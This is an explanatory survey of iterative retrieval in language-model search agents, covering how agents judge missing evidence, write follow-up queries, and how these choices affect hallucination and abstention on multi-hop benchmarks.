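# Iterative query refinement in retrieval-augmented language models: choosing the next search, and whether it reduces hallucination

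## What a search agent does that single-shot retrieval does not

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) helps a language model answer a question by giving it documents fetched by a search system. A model's knowledge from training stops at some date, has gaps, and leaves out anything private, such as a client's files. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call RAG the default way to address these limits in their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. The simplest form of RAG, single-shot retrieval, runs one search with the user's question, and the model answers from the results. Iterative retrieval runs several searches, and each query can depend on earlier results. A search agent is a language model that directs iterative retrieval itself, writing the queries and deciding when to stop and answer.

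Developers add extra searches to answer questions that need more than one. They also hope to reduce hallucination, meaning claims that a model presents as fact although neither the evidence nor reliable knowledge supports them. Extra searches can achieve one of these aims without the other.

### Passages, retrievers and k

Before anyone asks a question, the builder of a RAG system cuts the documents into passages short enough to search and to give to a model. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a benchmark built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft, cuts 2,642 pages into 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters each. A program called a retriever scores the passages against a query and returns the k best, where the builder picks k.

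Keyword search, usually with a scoring formula called BM25, ranks passages higher when they contain the query's words, especially rare ones. It takes little compute and is reliable for names and identifiers, but it misses passages that say the same thing in other words. Embedding search handles paraphrase better. A neural network turns the query and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get nearby vectors. The retriever then returns the passages whose vectors are nearest the query's. Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the two rankings.

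The answering model receives only the top k passages, so it can't use anything ranked lower. Raising k helps up to a point, but it also adds irrelevant passages, and models make poor use of material in the middle of a long input. Thakur and colleagues used hybrid search with k = 5. The passage with the needed fact was among the five for 91.0% of the 700 questions that their documents could answer.

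Each of those questions depends on one passage. A multi-hop question needs several facts, and one fact tells you what to look up next. A single search does far worse on these questions. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, measured this on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a test set whose questions need two to four linked facts. With the question alone as the query, keyword search returned every needed passage in its top five results for 9.8% of the questions, and a small embedding model did so for 18.9%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five raised these figures only to 15.5% and 27.1%. The embedding model's top five included every needed passage for 32.2% of the two-hop questions, 7.0% of the three-hop ones, and none of the 166 four-hop ones.

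*Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) explains why a single search can fail. Suppose someone asks which novel by the author of *Armada* Steven Spielberg is going to film. The helpful page is about Ernest Cline, whose name is not in the question. No similarity score between the question and the pages can make up for that, because the searcher has to read about *Armada* before knowing whom to search for. Qi and colleagues compared ten documents fetched with the original question against five from each of two queries that they had derived using the target documents. The two queries improved recall of the second document needed for an answer by 49.09%, against 6.68% for the first. Because the queries relied on the target documents, the gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a working system gets.

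### The loop

A compact notation comes from *DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark that tests research agents among misleading documents. Let H_t be the history after t searches: the question, the queries so far, and the text they returned. At the start, H_0 holds only the question. The agent maps H_t to an action u_t, which is either a new query or "stop". If it is a query, the retriever returns some text x_{t+1}, and the history grows:

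H_{t+1} = (H_t, u_t, x_{t+1})

If the action is "stop", an answer rule turns the history into a reply. A budget B caps the number of searches. In practice one language model usually both picks the actions and writes the reply, but it is useful to distinguish the two tasks because an agent can search badly, or search well and still misuse what it found.

Single-shot retrieval searches once, using the user's question as the query, and then stops regardless of what it finds. An agent can use words it learned from the retrieved documents in later queries, and it can decide whether to keep searching based on what it has found.

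Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from other iterative systems by who controls the order of steps. A program that always searches three times is iterative but not an agent, because its designer made the decisions in advance. The iterative system in *DeclineCraft* falls in between: it starts with five passages and lets the model request up to two more rounds if it judges the passages insufficient. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formal loop with a wider choice of actions, including reasoning steps and calls to other tools. Limits on the loop also vary widely. The experiments in *DRNoise* allow up to 100 iterations, whereas Search-R1, a search agent that Qiu and colleagues tested, makes at most four searches by default.

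The method is older than today's chat assistants. GoldEn Retriever, a 2019 system by Qi and colleagues, picked its second query out of the text returned by the first. WebGPT (2021) had a language model search and navigate the web through a text interface to gather evidence before answering. ReAct (2022) prompted a model to alternate written reasoning with actions such as searches, so that each result could change the next step. Mishra and colleagues treat it as a foundation of the later agents. By 2025 AI companies were selling the loop as "deep research", a mode that produces long reports with citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch write in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) that every major provider now has such a mode.

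### A worked example: the Norwick Trials

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) at Amazon Web Services built small collections of fictional documents to study how an agent's starting point skews its search. Since the people and places are made up, no model can know the answers from training. One question is "Which organization was founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials?" The agent has a keyword search that returns the titles and snippets of up to three documents, and a second tool that opens one document in full. Four short documents lead to the answer.

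| Document | What it contains | What it gives the agent to search for |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation | The delegation |
| Delegation | Dagny Hollman led the delegation and was the curator | Dagny Hollman |
| Biography | Hollman left the observatory in 1951 and set up a new organization in Harrowgate | An organization that began in Harrowgate in 1951 |
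| Founding record | Cobalt Laboratories began in Harrowgate in 1951, with Hollman as founding director | Nothing further: this is the answer |

The question contains the words "organization", "founded", "curator" and "Norwick Trials", but the last document, the founding record, contains none of them. A retriever that trims words to their stems would match "founded" with "founding", and embedding search would pick up the shared idea. However, the collection also holds founding records for unrelated organizations, such as Solstice Foundry and Foxglove Works, and those match about as well. Documents that name the Norwick Trials also compete for the same three places in the results. When Xiao and Yu's search tool gets a query about the trials' organizing committee, all three results have the Norwick Trials in their titles.

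An agent can reach the answer in steps. A first query about the curator of the Norwick Trials can retrieve the event and delegation documents together, and H_1 then contains a name that was not in H_0, Dagny Hollman. Searching for her leads to the biography and perhaps also to the founding record, which names her too. If only the biography appears, the agent can search a third time using the year and town it gives. A four-document question may therefore take two or three searches, so the number of hops is a poor predictor of the number of rounds.

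After the biography, the history holds the founder, the year and the town, but not the organization's name. That missing name is a gap, a fact that the answer needs and the evidence gathered so far does not contain. An agent that stops here has to guess or admit that it does not know. The collection also contains a misleading chain of documents that runs from the organizing committee through Ilsa Kalvane to a company called Meridian Analytics and never connects to the curator. Xiao and Yu use that dead end to test whether agents change course.

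Real collections are structured the same way. *SAG2* (Wu, Liang and Li, 2026) discusses the question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" One passage gives the birthplace as Montebello, New York. Another places Montebello in Rockland County but shares few words with the question. *IndexRAG* (2026) includes a case where a single search missed such a passage. Asked where the director of the film *Aylwin* was born, the system retrieved the film's page, which named Henry Edwards as the director, and two passages about unrelated directors. The passage with his birthplace was in the store but outside the top three, and the model answered with the director's name.

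On MuSiQue, Wu and colleagues found all the needed passages in the top ten for 17.5% of questions with one keyword search, and for 63.9% when an agent could use the same search method up to three times. Part of the gain comes from selection, because the agent also chose which ten passages to keep from all its results. As a rough check on this effect, a different model re-sorted the top 100 results of a single keyword search, which reached 36.0%. Better sorting seems to account for a good part of the gain, and most of the rest plausibly comes from passages that the first query could not reach.

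An agent can also try other words when the first ones fail, which reduces the main weakness of keyword search. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports that keyword search can rival embedding search in deep research if it is well configured, returns enough results and is used by a capable model.

### Five failures under one name

People use "hallucination" for several kinds of failure, and a study that counts one may miss the others. The simplest kind is a wrong answer. An agent that replies "Meridian Analytics" to the Norwick question is wrong, even if it copied the name correctly from a document.

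A claim can also be true without being supported by the source it cites. Suppose the agent correctly answers "Cobalt Laboratories" but cites the biography, which never names the company. The answer would pass a test of accuracy but fail a test of citations. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) classifies such errors under grounding, and counts a claim as fabrication if no evidence in the agent's recorded run supports it.

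Search agents also invent references. Rao and colleagues call a web address hallucinated if it fails to load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, has no copy from any date. If it fails to load but the archive has a copy, they call it stale. By this measure, 10.7% of the addresses from two deep research agents were hallucinated, against 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. The rate was 3.5% for OpenAI's agent and 13.3% for Google's, so repeated searching cannot fully explain the difference. In academic references, pure invention may be less common than distortion. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 6.0% of the hallucinated citations were outright fabrications, and most looked like distorted versions of real works.

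The other two failures arise when the model has no way to know the answer. Thakur and colleagues froze their Minecraft documents at the end of March 2025 and then asked how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The wiki documented that item only from July, and the correct answer is 4. Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, replying that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor and did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, should have abstained but confidently answered 8. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial, which means asserting without support that something named in the question does not exist. A list of four older materials does not show that no fifth has been added, so the denial is unsupported, though it is easy to mistake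 for caution.

A method can reduce one of these failures and increase another because the same change affects both answerable and unanswerable questions. Each further search adds related text to the history, which makes the agent more likely to find the missing fact if it exists, but gives it more plausible material for an answer even if it doesn't. In *DeclineCraft*, averaged over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, a single search raised accuracy from 24.3% to 68.5% compared with no search, and correct abstention on the unanswerable questions from 17.1% to 56.4%. Letting the models search again raised accuracy only to 69.3% and lowered correct abstention to 46.4%. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, rightly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, then searched further and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment cannot show whether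 the follow-up queries, the extra text or the wording of the self-check caused the fall in correct abstention.

Making a model more cautious can also make it decline questions it should attempt. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests whether models describe things that do not exist, and the models that abstained more on those also tended to abstain more on things that do exist. Thakur and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with Trust-Align 3B, a small model that its developers trained to abstain. It correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

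## Judging what the evidence still lacks

After each search, an agent has to decide whether the passages it has are sufficient to answer the question. If they aren't, it also has to list the gaps to guide the next query. The gap judge, usually a language model with its own prompt, does both. Designs differ mainly in how much they rely on the model's overall impression of the evidence.

### One verdict on the whole context

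The simplest gap judge reads the question and all the passages, then outputs whether the passages could support an answer. Joren and colleagues built one in *Sufficient Context* (2025). As Zhang (2026) explains in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, a strong model labels the context as sufficient or not. The system then uses that label and the answering model's confidence in its own answer to decide whether to answer or abstain. If the judge outputs only "no", the agent has no information about what to search for next.

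Two of Joren's co-authors at Google have since described a judge that does name what is missing. The judge in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) reads the question, the retrieved snippets and a rough draft of the answer. In their example, a doctor asks for a patient's discharge medications, dietary restrictions and any allergic reactions during a hospital stay. The first search finds the medications and dietary restrictions. The judge marks the context as insufficient, reports that allergic reactions are missing, and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events". The second search finds the allergic reactions.

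Google tested the system on FramesQA, a set of 824 multi-step questions with 2,676 PDF documents. The system answered 90.1% correctly even when it had to pick the right collection out of four. Rashtchian and Juan report an accuracy gain over standard RAG of "up to 34%" on factuality datasets, but they don't say whether that means percentage points. They also don't report results for the same system without its gap judge, so much of the gain might come from the planning, the rewritten queries or the extra searches.

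A single verdict on whether the evidence is sufficient can go wrong when the passages mention everything in the question but lack one fact. The Norwick question, for example, asks for the organization founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials. Suppose the second search returns Dagny Hollman's biography and the founding record of Solstice Foundry, an unrelated organization. The context now covers the trials, the curator, the fact that she founded an organization, and the name of an organization, but nothing in it connects Hollman to Solstice Foundry. A model that only has to judge whether the context looks sufficient could easily classify it as sufficient, and the answer might then be "Solstice Foundry".

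### A checklist of required findings

A checklist makes the model write down what the question needs before it assesses the evidence. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) prompts the model to list the "required findings", state what the evidence confirms for each, list the remaining gaps, and finish with yes or no. The model should say yes only if the evidence confirms every finding. It makes a new list from the question in each round, and the system answers after at most three rounds.

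For the Norwick question the list needs only two findings, although four documents lead to the answer. If the first search returns the event and delegation documents and the second adds the biography, the checklist looks like this:

| Required finding | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the curator of the Norwick Trials? | Met: Dagny Hollman | Met: Dagny Hollman |
| Which organization did the curator found? | Missing | Missing: the biography gives a year and a town but no name |
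| Gap to search for | The organization that Dagny Hollman founded | The name of the organization that Hollman started in Harrowgate in 1951 |
| Sufficient? | No | No |

The Solstice Foundry record can't fill the second row because Hollman doesn't appear in it. The gap is now more specific, so the next query can use better search terms.

In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) reduce the checklist to a short form that a program can read. Their judge outputs "sufficient: true" or "sufficient: false". If the evidence is insufficient, it also outputs gap items, each with a category, a target, a slot and a description. After round two, the Norwick item might have the category "attribute", the target "organization founded by Dagny Hollman in Harrowgate in 1951" and the slot "name". To train the judge, they ran the search loop on training questions, had GPT-4o-mini label 2,804 snapshots of the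 evidence taken during the search, and fine-tuned a small Llama model on those labels.

The two systems also differ in how much the judge may infer. FAIR-RAG prompts its judge to draw conclusions, such as a nationality from a birthplace, and forbids the phrase "it does not explicitly state". This avoids searches for facts that no document spells out, but it also lets the judge fill a gap by guessing. S2G-RAG's judge may rely only on the collected text, even if the model could answer without it.

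For the results below, both teams used embedding search and had Llama 3 8B write the answers. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, here on a scale of 0 to 100. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, while one article is often enough to answer a TriviaQA question.

| System | Test set | F1 | Best iterative baseline | Single-shot retrieval |
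|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR-RAG, three rounds | HotpotQA | 44.7 | 37.0 | 34.2 |
| FAIR-RAG, three rounds | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 30.5 | 25.1 | 18.0 |
| FAIR-RAG, three rounds | MuSiQue | 26.7 | 19.0 | 14.9 |
| FAIR-RAG, three rounds | TriviaQA | 72.1 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| S2G-RAG, up to four rounds | HotpotQA | 53.5 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| S2G-RAG, up to four rounds | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 45.3 | 38.3 | 21.0 |
| S2G-RAG, up to four rounds | TriviaQA | 78.0 | 75.9 | 68.3 |

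The two systems' scores aren't comparable because their document collections and question samples differ. F1 also favors short answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, IRCoT, an older system that alternates reasoning and search, had an F1 of only 8.5, but a model that graded meaning rather than wording accepted 48.8% of its answers, compared with 45.0% of FAIR-RAG's.

The checklist doesn't account for all of the gain over single-shot retrieval either. FAIR-RAG reaches 39.8 on HotpotQA with just one round, because it splits the question into as many as four queries and filters the results. Only the later rounds depend on the checklist, and they add about five points.

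Aghajani Asl and colleagues chose not to test FAIR-RAG without its gap judge, arguing that the remaining system would resemble older ones already in their comparison. Li and colleagues did run that test, on HotpotQA with keyword search. Without the judge, exact match (the share of answers identical to the reference) fell from 43.3% to 27.5%. An untrained judge with the same output format reached 39.2%, so the format seems to matter more than the training. However, removing the judge removes both the stopping decision and the queries built from gaps, so the 15.8-point loss reflects their combined effect.

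A larger model checked FAIR-RAG's judgments of whether the evidence was sufficient and agreed with 83.2% of them on MuSiQue, 81.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 72.0% on HotpotQA and 54.4% on TriviaQA. In a sample of 200 wrong answers, Aghajani Asl and colleagues traced 24.5% to the component that makes these judgments, which had misread the evidence (a family relationship, for example) or judged it complete too early.

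S2G-RAG's judge errs toward calling evidence insufficient. On HotpotQA, Li and colleagues report error rates of 6.44% for calling insufficient evidence sufficient and 31.60% for the reverse. They counted evidence as sufficient once the system had retrieved every document the question needs. But the judge receives only sentences selected from those documents, so some of its apparent mistakes may be correct judgments that a needed sentence was missing.

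### Testing whether the facts derive the answer

Zhang's system, CERTIFY, replaces the final verdict with a logical test. It uses Horn rules, which have the form "if all of these facts hold, then this one holds too". CERTIFY starts with the facts stated in the passages, applies every rule whose conditions are all present, adds the conclusions to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. The result, called the Horn closure, is everything that follows from the stated facts under the rules. The evidence is sufficient if the closure contains an answer to the question.

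In symbols, let S be the stated facts, and let each rule r have a set of required facts Req(r) and a conclusion h(r). One pass turns a set of facts X into

Φ(X) = S ∪ {h(r) : Req(r) ⊆ X}

and the closure is the smallest set that Φ leaves unchanged.

The Norwick question needs one rule of this kind: if the curator is Hollman, and a passage states that Hollman founded Y, then the answer is Y. After two rounds the first condition holds, but no passage gives a value for Y, so the closure contains no answer. Retrieving the founding record for Cobalt Laboratories would change that, but retrieving ten more passages about the trials would not.

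Language models still supply the inputs to this logic. CERTIFY works as follows:

1. A model splits the question into single-fact requirements, some of which depend on earlier answers.
2. The system searches for each requirement separately, filling in the names it has already found.
3. A model reads one passage at a time and either extracts the answer to that requirement or replies that there is none.
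4. The system checks that the passage is about the right person or thing. It accepts the passage if every word of the title appears in the requirement, and otherwise asks the model to verify the match.
5. The program computes the closure and discards every passage that the derivation doesn't need.

The output is either an answer with a "certificate" (the remaining passages and the derivation) or an abstention that names the unmet requirement. If the model extracted the facts correctly, the certificate guarantees that the passages state everything required, but not that they are true.

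To test such decisions, Zhang paired each answerable question with an unanswerable twin by deleting the passages that stated a needed fact. One question asks which of two films has the director who was born later. CERTIFY answered it from four passages. After Zhang deleted the birth date of one director, Jean-Paul Salomé, CERTIFY abstained and named "When was Jean-Paul Salomé born?" as the open requirement. S2G-RAG and Search-R1 answered anyway. Zhang drew this example from cases that CERTIFY got right and at least two other systems got wrong, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how often it helps.

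A decision counts as right if the system answers the original correctly or abstains on the twin, so a system that always abstains scores 50%. CERTIFY scored 78.7% on 427 pairs from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 60.4% on 661 pairs from MuSiQue. Search-R1 scored 38.2% and 32.1%, mostly because it answered 90.4% and 81.5% of the twins. S2G-RAG scored 58.8% and 53.1%, but with an untrained judge, because the trained one is not public.

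Those comparisons mix the gap judge with everything else in each system. Zhang also tried different judges on the evidence that CERTIFY had collected:

| What decides | Twins answered, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Right decisions, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Right decisions, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, given all passages and the list of requirements | 39.8% | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, one verdict on all passages | 6.3% | 63.5% | 53.6% |
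| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one verdict on all passages | 2.3% | 69.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, given a table of the value found for each requirement | 14.1% | 75.8% | 61.0% |
| Horn closure | 8.2% | 78.7% | 60.4% |

The small model, Qwen3-8B, did worse when given a list of the requirements with all the passages than when asked for a single verdict, though the prompts differed too. It did far better with a table that showed which value, if any, the passages gave for each requirement. The closure then added 2.9 points on one test set and nothing on the other. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking each requirement against each passage separately, with little from the closure on these questions. Part of the improvement also comes from better answers, because the table leaves out irrelevant text.

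The table also weakens the case against single verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's single verdicts let through fewer unanswerable questions than the closure did, and when Zhang applied both methods to the same set of answers, they performed about equally well. A single verdict can miss an absent fact, but a capable model often detects the absence, and current models are stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Structure has other advantages. Among the abstentions where Zhang could trace the deleted fact, CERTIFY named the right missing requirement 87.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random pick. On the answerable questions where CERTIFY did not abstain, the answering model was right 80.0% of the time using the certificate and 56.7% using everything retrieved.

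CERTIFY needs 17 to 22 model calls per question, compared with four for Search-R1. It declines many questions that it could have answered with better retrieval. It correctly answered only 30.8% of the answerable MuSiQue questions, against 47.2% for Search-R1, and its searches found all the needed passages for 52.8% of them. When Zhang moved the test to 21 million Wikipedia passages, CERTIFY with the 8B model made the right decision on 50.0% of the MuSiQue pairs, the same score it would get by always abstaining.

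### When the checklist is wrong

A checklist makes the search more focused, so a mistake in it does more damage. Suppose the model misreads the Norwick question and lists the head of the organizing committee instead of the curator. The searches then lead to Ilsa Kalvane and Meridian Analytics, the dead end in Xiao and Yu's collection. Each round checks off another item until the judge declares the evidence sufficient, but for the wrong question. FAIR-RAG's prompt tells the model to ignore anything that isn't on its list. Rewriting the list each round gives the model a chance to correct the mistake, but CERTIFY writes its requirements only once, at the start.

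Li and colleagues published a real trace of a similar failure. The question asks which national historic district lies near a village in Philipstown, New York, and the answer is the Valhalla Highlands Historic District. The first search returned two villages, Cold Spring and Nelsonville. The judge chose Nelsonville and listed a historic district near it as the missing information. When that search failed, the next gap items were about the Fish and Fur Club, which is a building in Nelsonville, and a sentence stating that Nelsonville itself was a historic district. The fourth round was still about the club. The system never retrieved the right document, and after its last search it answered "Cold Spring Historic District". The judge correctly reported insufficient evidence in every round but kept misidentifying the missing fact.

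A list can also include unnecessary requirements. If the Norwick checklist included the year and town in which Hollman founded her organization, the judge would reject evidence that already names Cobalt Laboratories and its founder. Horn rules can avoid this by allowing several routes to the same conclusion. Zhang tested this on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles with known rules. A plan that fixed one route in advance missed 20.6% of the provable answers, while the closure missed none. For ordinary questions, though, CERTIFY's model writes a single set of requirements, so an unnecessary item can still block an answer.

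On standard benchmarks, bad requirement lists seem to be a minor problem. An earlier variant of CERTIFY's decision rule made the right decision on 68.7% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA pairs when the model wrote the requirements, and on 68.0% when they came from the dataset's annotations. On MuSiQue the figures were 57.3% and 55.9%. But people's questions are often less cleanly structured than benchmark questions. Aghajani Asl and colleagues attributed 9.0% of FAIR-RAG's errors to the step that splits up the question, often because it accepted a false assumption in the question.

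### What to keep between rounds

The judge needs the evidence from every round, which accumulates quickly. Four rounds of six documents can add up to 24, and much of that text is repetitive or irrelevant. Many agents therefore carry a shorter record from one round to the next.

One common form is a running summary. AgentKGV, which Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentKGV*, checks individual database facts against documents. After each search, a separate model merges the old summary S_t, the latest query q_t and its results R_t:

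S_{t+1} = Summarizer(S_t, q_t, R_t)

The agent reads the latest results in full and everything older in summary, which limits the length of the input. The record of past searches helps the agent avoid repeating them. On facts involving rare relations, the untrained system scored about the same as IRCoT (83.2 against 83.4 on an F1 measure averaged over true and false facts) but used 1.8 searches per fact instead of 5.4. That result reflects the whole design, including the agent's option to skip searching when it already knows the answer.

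When a model summarizes what it has retrieved, it has to select details before it is clear which ones the next search will need. "Hollman left the observatory and started her own organization" is an accurate summary of her biography, but it omits 1951 and Harrowgate, the best clues for the next query. Smooth prose can also hide missing information, which is why Aghajani Asl and colleagues preferred a checklist.

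Li and colleagues found that exact match on HotpotQA fell from 39.5% when the system kept the full text of the documents to 36.9% when a model summarized them. It rose to 43.3% when the model picked out useful sentences and the system copied them word for word. The selected sentences were also slightly shorter than the summaries. Because the model returns only sentence numbers, it can't add an invented fact to the evidence, but it can still leave out a neighboring sentence that shows who "she" refers to.

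Notes written by a model can beat full text if they have more structure. In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, Dong, Lin and Ding (2026) turn each document into a record with a relevance label, a short summary, the extracted facts and a confidence score. They also keep the records of irrelevant documents, so that the judge can steer the next query away from unproductive searches. With GPT-4.1-mini and up to five rounds, F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 64.2, against 50.3 for the best baseline, Self-RAG, and 42.0 for single-shot retrieval. Replacing the records with raw text lowered F1 to 57.2, and dropping the irrelevant records lowered it to 61.1. The extracted facts may explain why these notes helped when Li's plain summaries hurt, but Dong and colleagues also used a stronger model.

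Keeping everything also has drawbacks. In tests on long conversations, *MemCoRe* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined a memory system that stored nearly all the original information. The system's top 20 results still missed close to half of the needed evidence, and 28.2% of the results were near-duplicates. The paper's own design merges duplicates into one short description for searching and stores the original wording beside it, so an agent that opens the note can still read details the description leaves out.

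## Writing the next query

Once an agent knows which fact is missing, it has to find search terms that will retrieve a document it hasn't seen. This can be the hardest part of a multi-hop question. Xiao and Yu generated 200 puzzles built like the Norwick one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all of them when it was given the right documents and no search tool.

Suppose the first search for the Norwick question has returned the event and delegation documents, so the agent knows that Dagny Hollman was the curator. It can build its next query in several ways:

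| Source of the query | Possible next query |
|---|---|
| The latest sentence of reasoning | The curator of the Norwick Trials was Dagny Hollman. |
| The question plus a draft answer | Which organization was founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials? The curator was Dagny Hollman. She founded the Halcyon Institute. So the answer is the Halcyon Institute. |
| The upcoming sentence, minus its doubtful words | Dagny Hollman founded the |
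| A sub-question | Which organization did Dagny Hollman found? |
| A phrase for the gap | name of organization founded by Dagny Hollman |
| The agent's free choice | "Dagny Hollman" founding director |

The Halcyon Institute is invented. It stands for the kind of wrong guess a model might make from the name of Hollman's observatory.

### Fixed recipes, 2022 to 2023

Early systems used a fixed rule to turn the model's own text into queries. IRCoT, described in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022), first searches with the question. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, which becomes the next query, and reads everything retrieved so far before writing another. The loop ends when a sentence contains "answer is:" or after eight steps.

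One example in the IRCoT paper asks in which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The coaster's Wikipedia page doesn't give the country, but once the model has written that Mack Rides built it, a search with that sentence can find text about the company. With GPT-3 writing the reasoning and a limit of 15 paragraphs, IRCoT found more of the needed paragraphs than a single search did, by 11.3 percentage points on HotpotQA, 22.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 12.5 on MuSiQue.

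The weakness of this recipe is that the latest sentence describes what the model has just worked out rather than what it needs to find next. In the Norwick example, the words "curator" and "Norwick Trials" are no longer useful, but they still pull in documents about the trials.

FLARE, a system that Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, searches with the sentence that the model is about to write. It works as follows:

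1. The model drafts the next sentence of its answer without looking at any retrieved documents.
2. The system checks the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word). If all of them are above a threshold, it keeps the sentence and doesn't search.
3. Otherwise it turns the draft into a query, either by deleting the low-probability tokens or by asking a question that the doubtful phrase would answer.
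4. The model rewrites the sentence using the search results.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Jiang and colleagues got 48.8% exact match when searching with the upcoming sentence, 39.0% with the previous sentence, and 39.4% with a single search using the question. The comparison may be unfair to IRCoT, which keeps the passages from earlier searches, because all the systems in this test discarded them.

Iter-RetGen uses more text still. Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, let the model write a complete answer, attach it to the question, and search with both. The model then writes a new answer from the new passages. In symbols, if q is the question, y_t the answer in round t, and D(·) the passages that a query returns,

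y_t = Model(D(y_{t−1} + q), q)

with an empty draft in the first round. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that a grading model accepted rose from 65.5% after one round to 71.2% after two and 73.4% after four. On two-hop questions from MuSiQue it rose from 38.1% to 41.0% in the second round and then stopped improving.

The model can also write sub-questions, as in the 2022 method Self-Ask. In Jiang's tests on 2WikiMultiHopQA, this approach scored 47.8%, close to the full FLARE system's 51.0%, but it relied on worked examples that people had written for that task. Jiang and colleagues also tried giving the model general instructions and letting it write any query, which is roughly what today's agents do. This scored only 42.4%, so in 2023 a fixed procedure worked better than an open-ended one, at least with that GPT-3.5 model. Newer systems have replaced fixed procedures with gap descriptions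 like S2G-RAG's, or with models trained to choose their own queries.

### When the query contains a guess

A draft answer can help a search find the document that contains the real answer. HyDE, a method covered in the review by Tang and colleagues, has a model invent a plausible answer and searches with that text, on the theory that documents look more like answers than like questions. However, Tang and colleagues point out that the retriever will match the invented text whether or not the collection supports it.

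A wrong guess in the query sometimes does no harm. Shao and colleagues give the example of a question about the height of the player who won the 2015 Rising Star award in Australian football. The first search identified Jesse Hogan but not his height, and the model's draft gave it as 198 cm. The second search, which included this draft in the query, still found Hogan's page because his correct name was enough to find it, and the model corrected the height to 195 cm.

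A wrong name in the draft is worse. If the Norwick draft names the Halcyon Institute, the query will favor documents about the Halcyon Observatory, where Hollman used to work. If it names the wrong curator, every later search may be about the wrong person. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, warns that such a mistake can lead to a coherent answer about the wrong subject. Huang adds that a full-answer draft contains more relationships that could help the search than a single-sentence draft does, but also more unsupported assumptions.

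FLARE removes some wrong guesses from the query by deleting words that the model generated with low probability. This raised exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 48.8% to 51.0%, but a wrong name generated with high probability stays in the query. A sub-question or gap phrase is safer because it leaves the unknown part blank, though it can still contain an error from an earlier step.

### Learning from the final answer

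In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose its own queries without showing it examples of good ones. As the model reasons in writing, it can put a query between two markers. The system then runs the query, inserts the results into the text, and lets the model continue. The training method, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt many questions and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

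Jin and colleagues tried two training algorithms. The simpler one to follow is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *ReSearch* (2025), another early project of this kind, also uses. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group. If r_i is the reward for trajectory i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

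Training makes the text of trajectories with positive advantages more likely and the text of those with negative advantages less likely. Here are four possible attempts at the Norwick question, all of which start with the query "curator of the Norwick Trials":

| Attempt | Later queries | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | organization founded by Dagny Hollman | Cobalt Laboratories | 1 | +1 |
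| B | Norwick Trials organizing committee; then Dagny Hollman | Cobalt Laboratories | 1 | +1 |
| C | organization founded by Dagny Hollman | Solstice Foundry | 0 | −1 |
| D | Norwick Trials organizing committee; then Ilsa Kalvane | Meridian Analytics | 0 | −1 |

The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their mean is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore 0.5 / 0.5 = +1 for A and B, and −0.5 / 0.5 = −1 for C and D.

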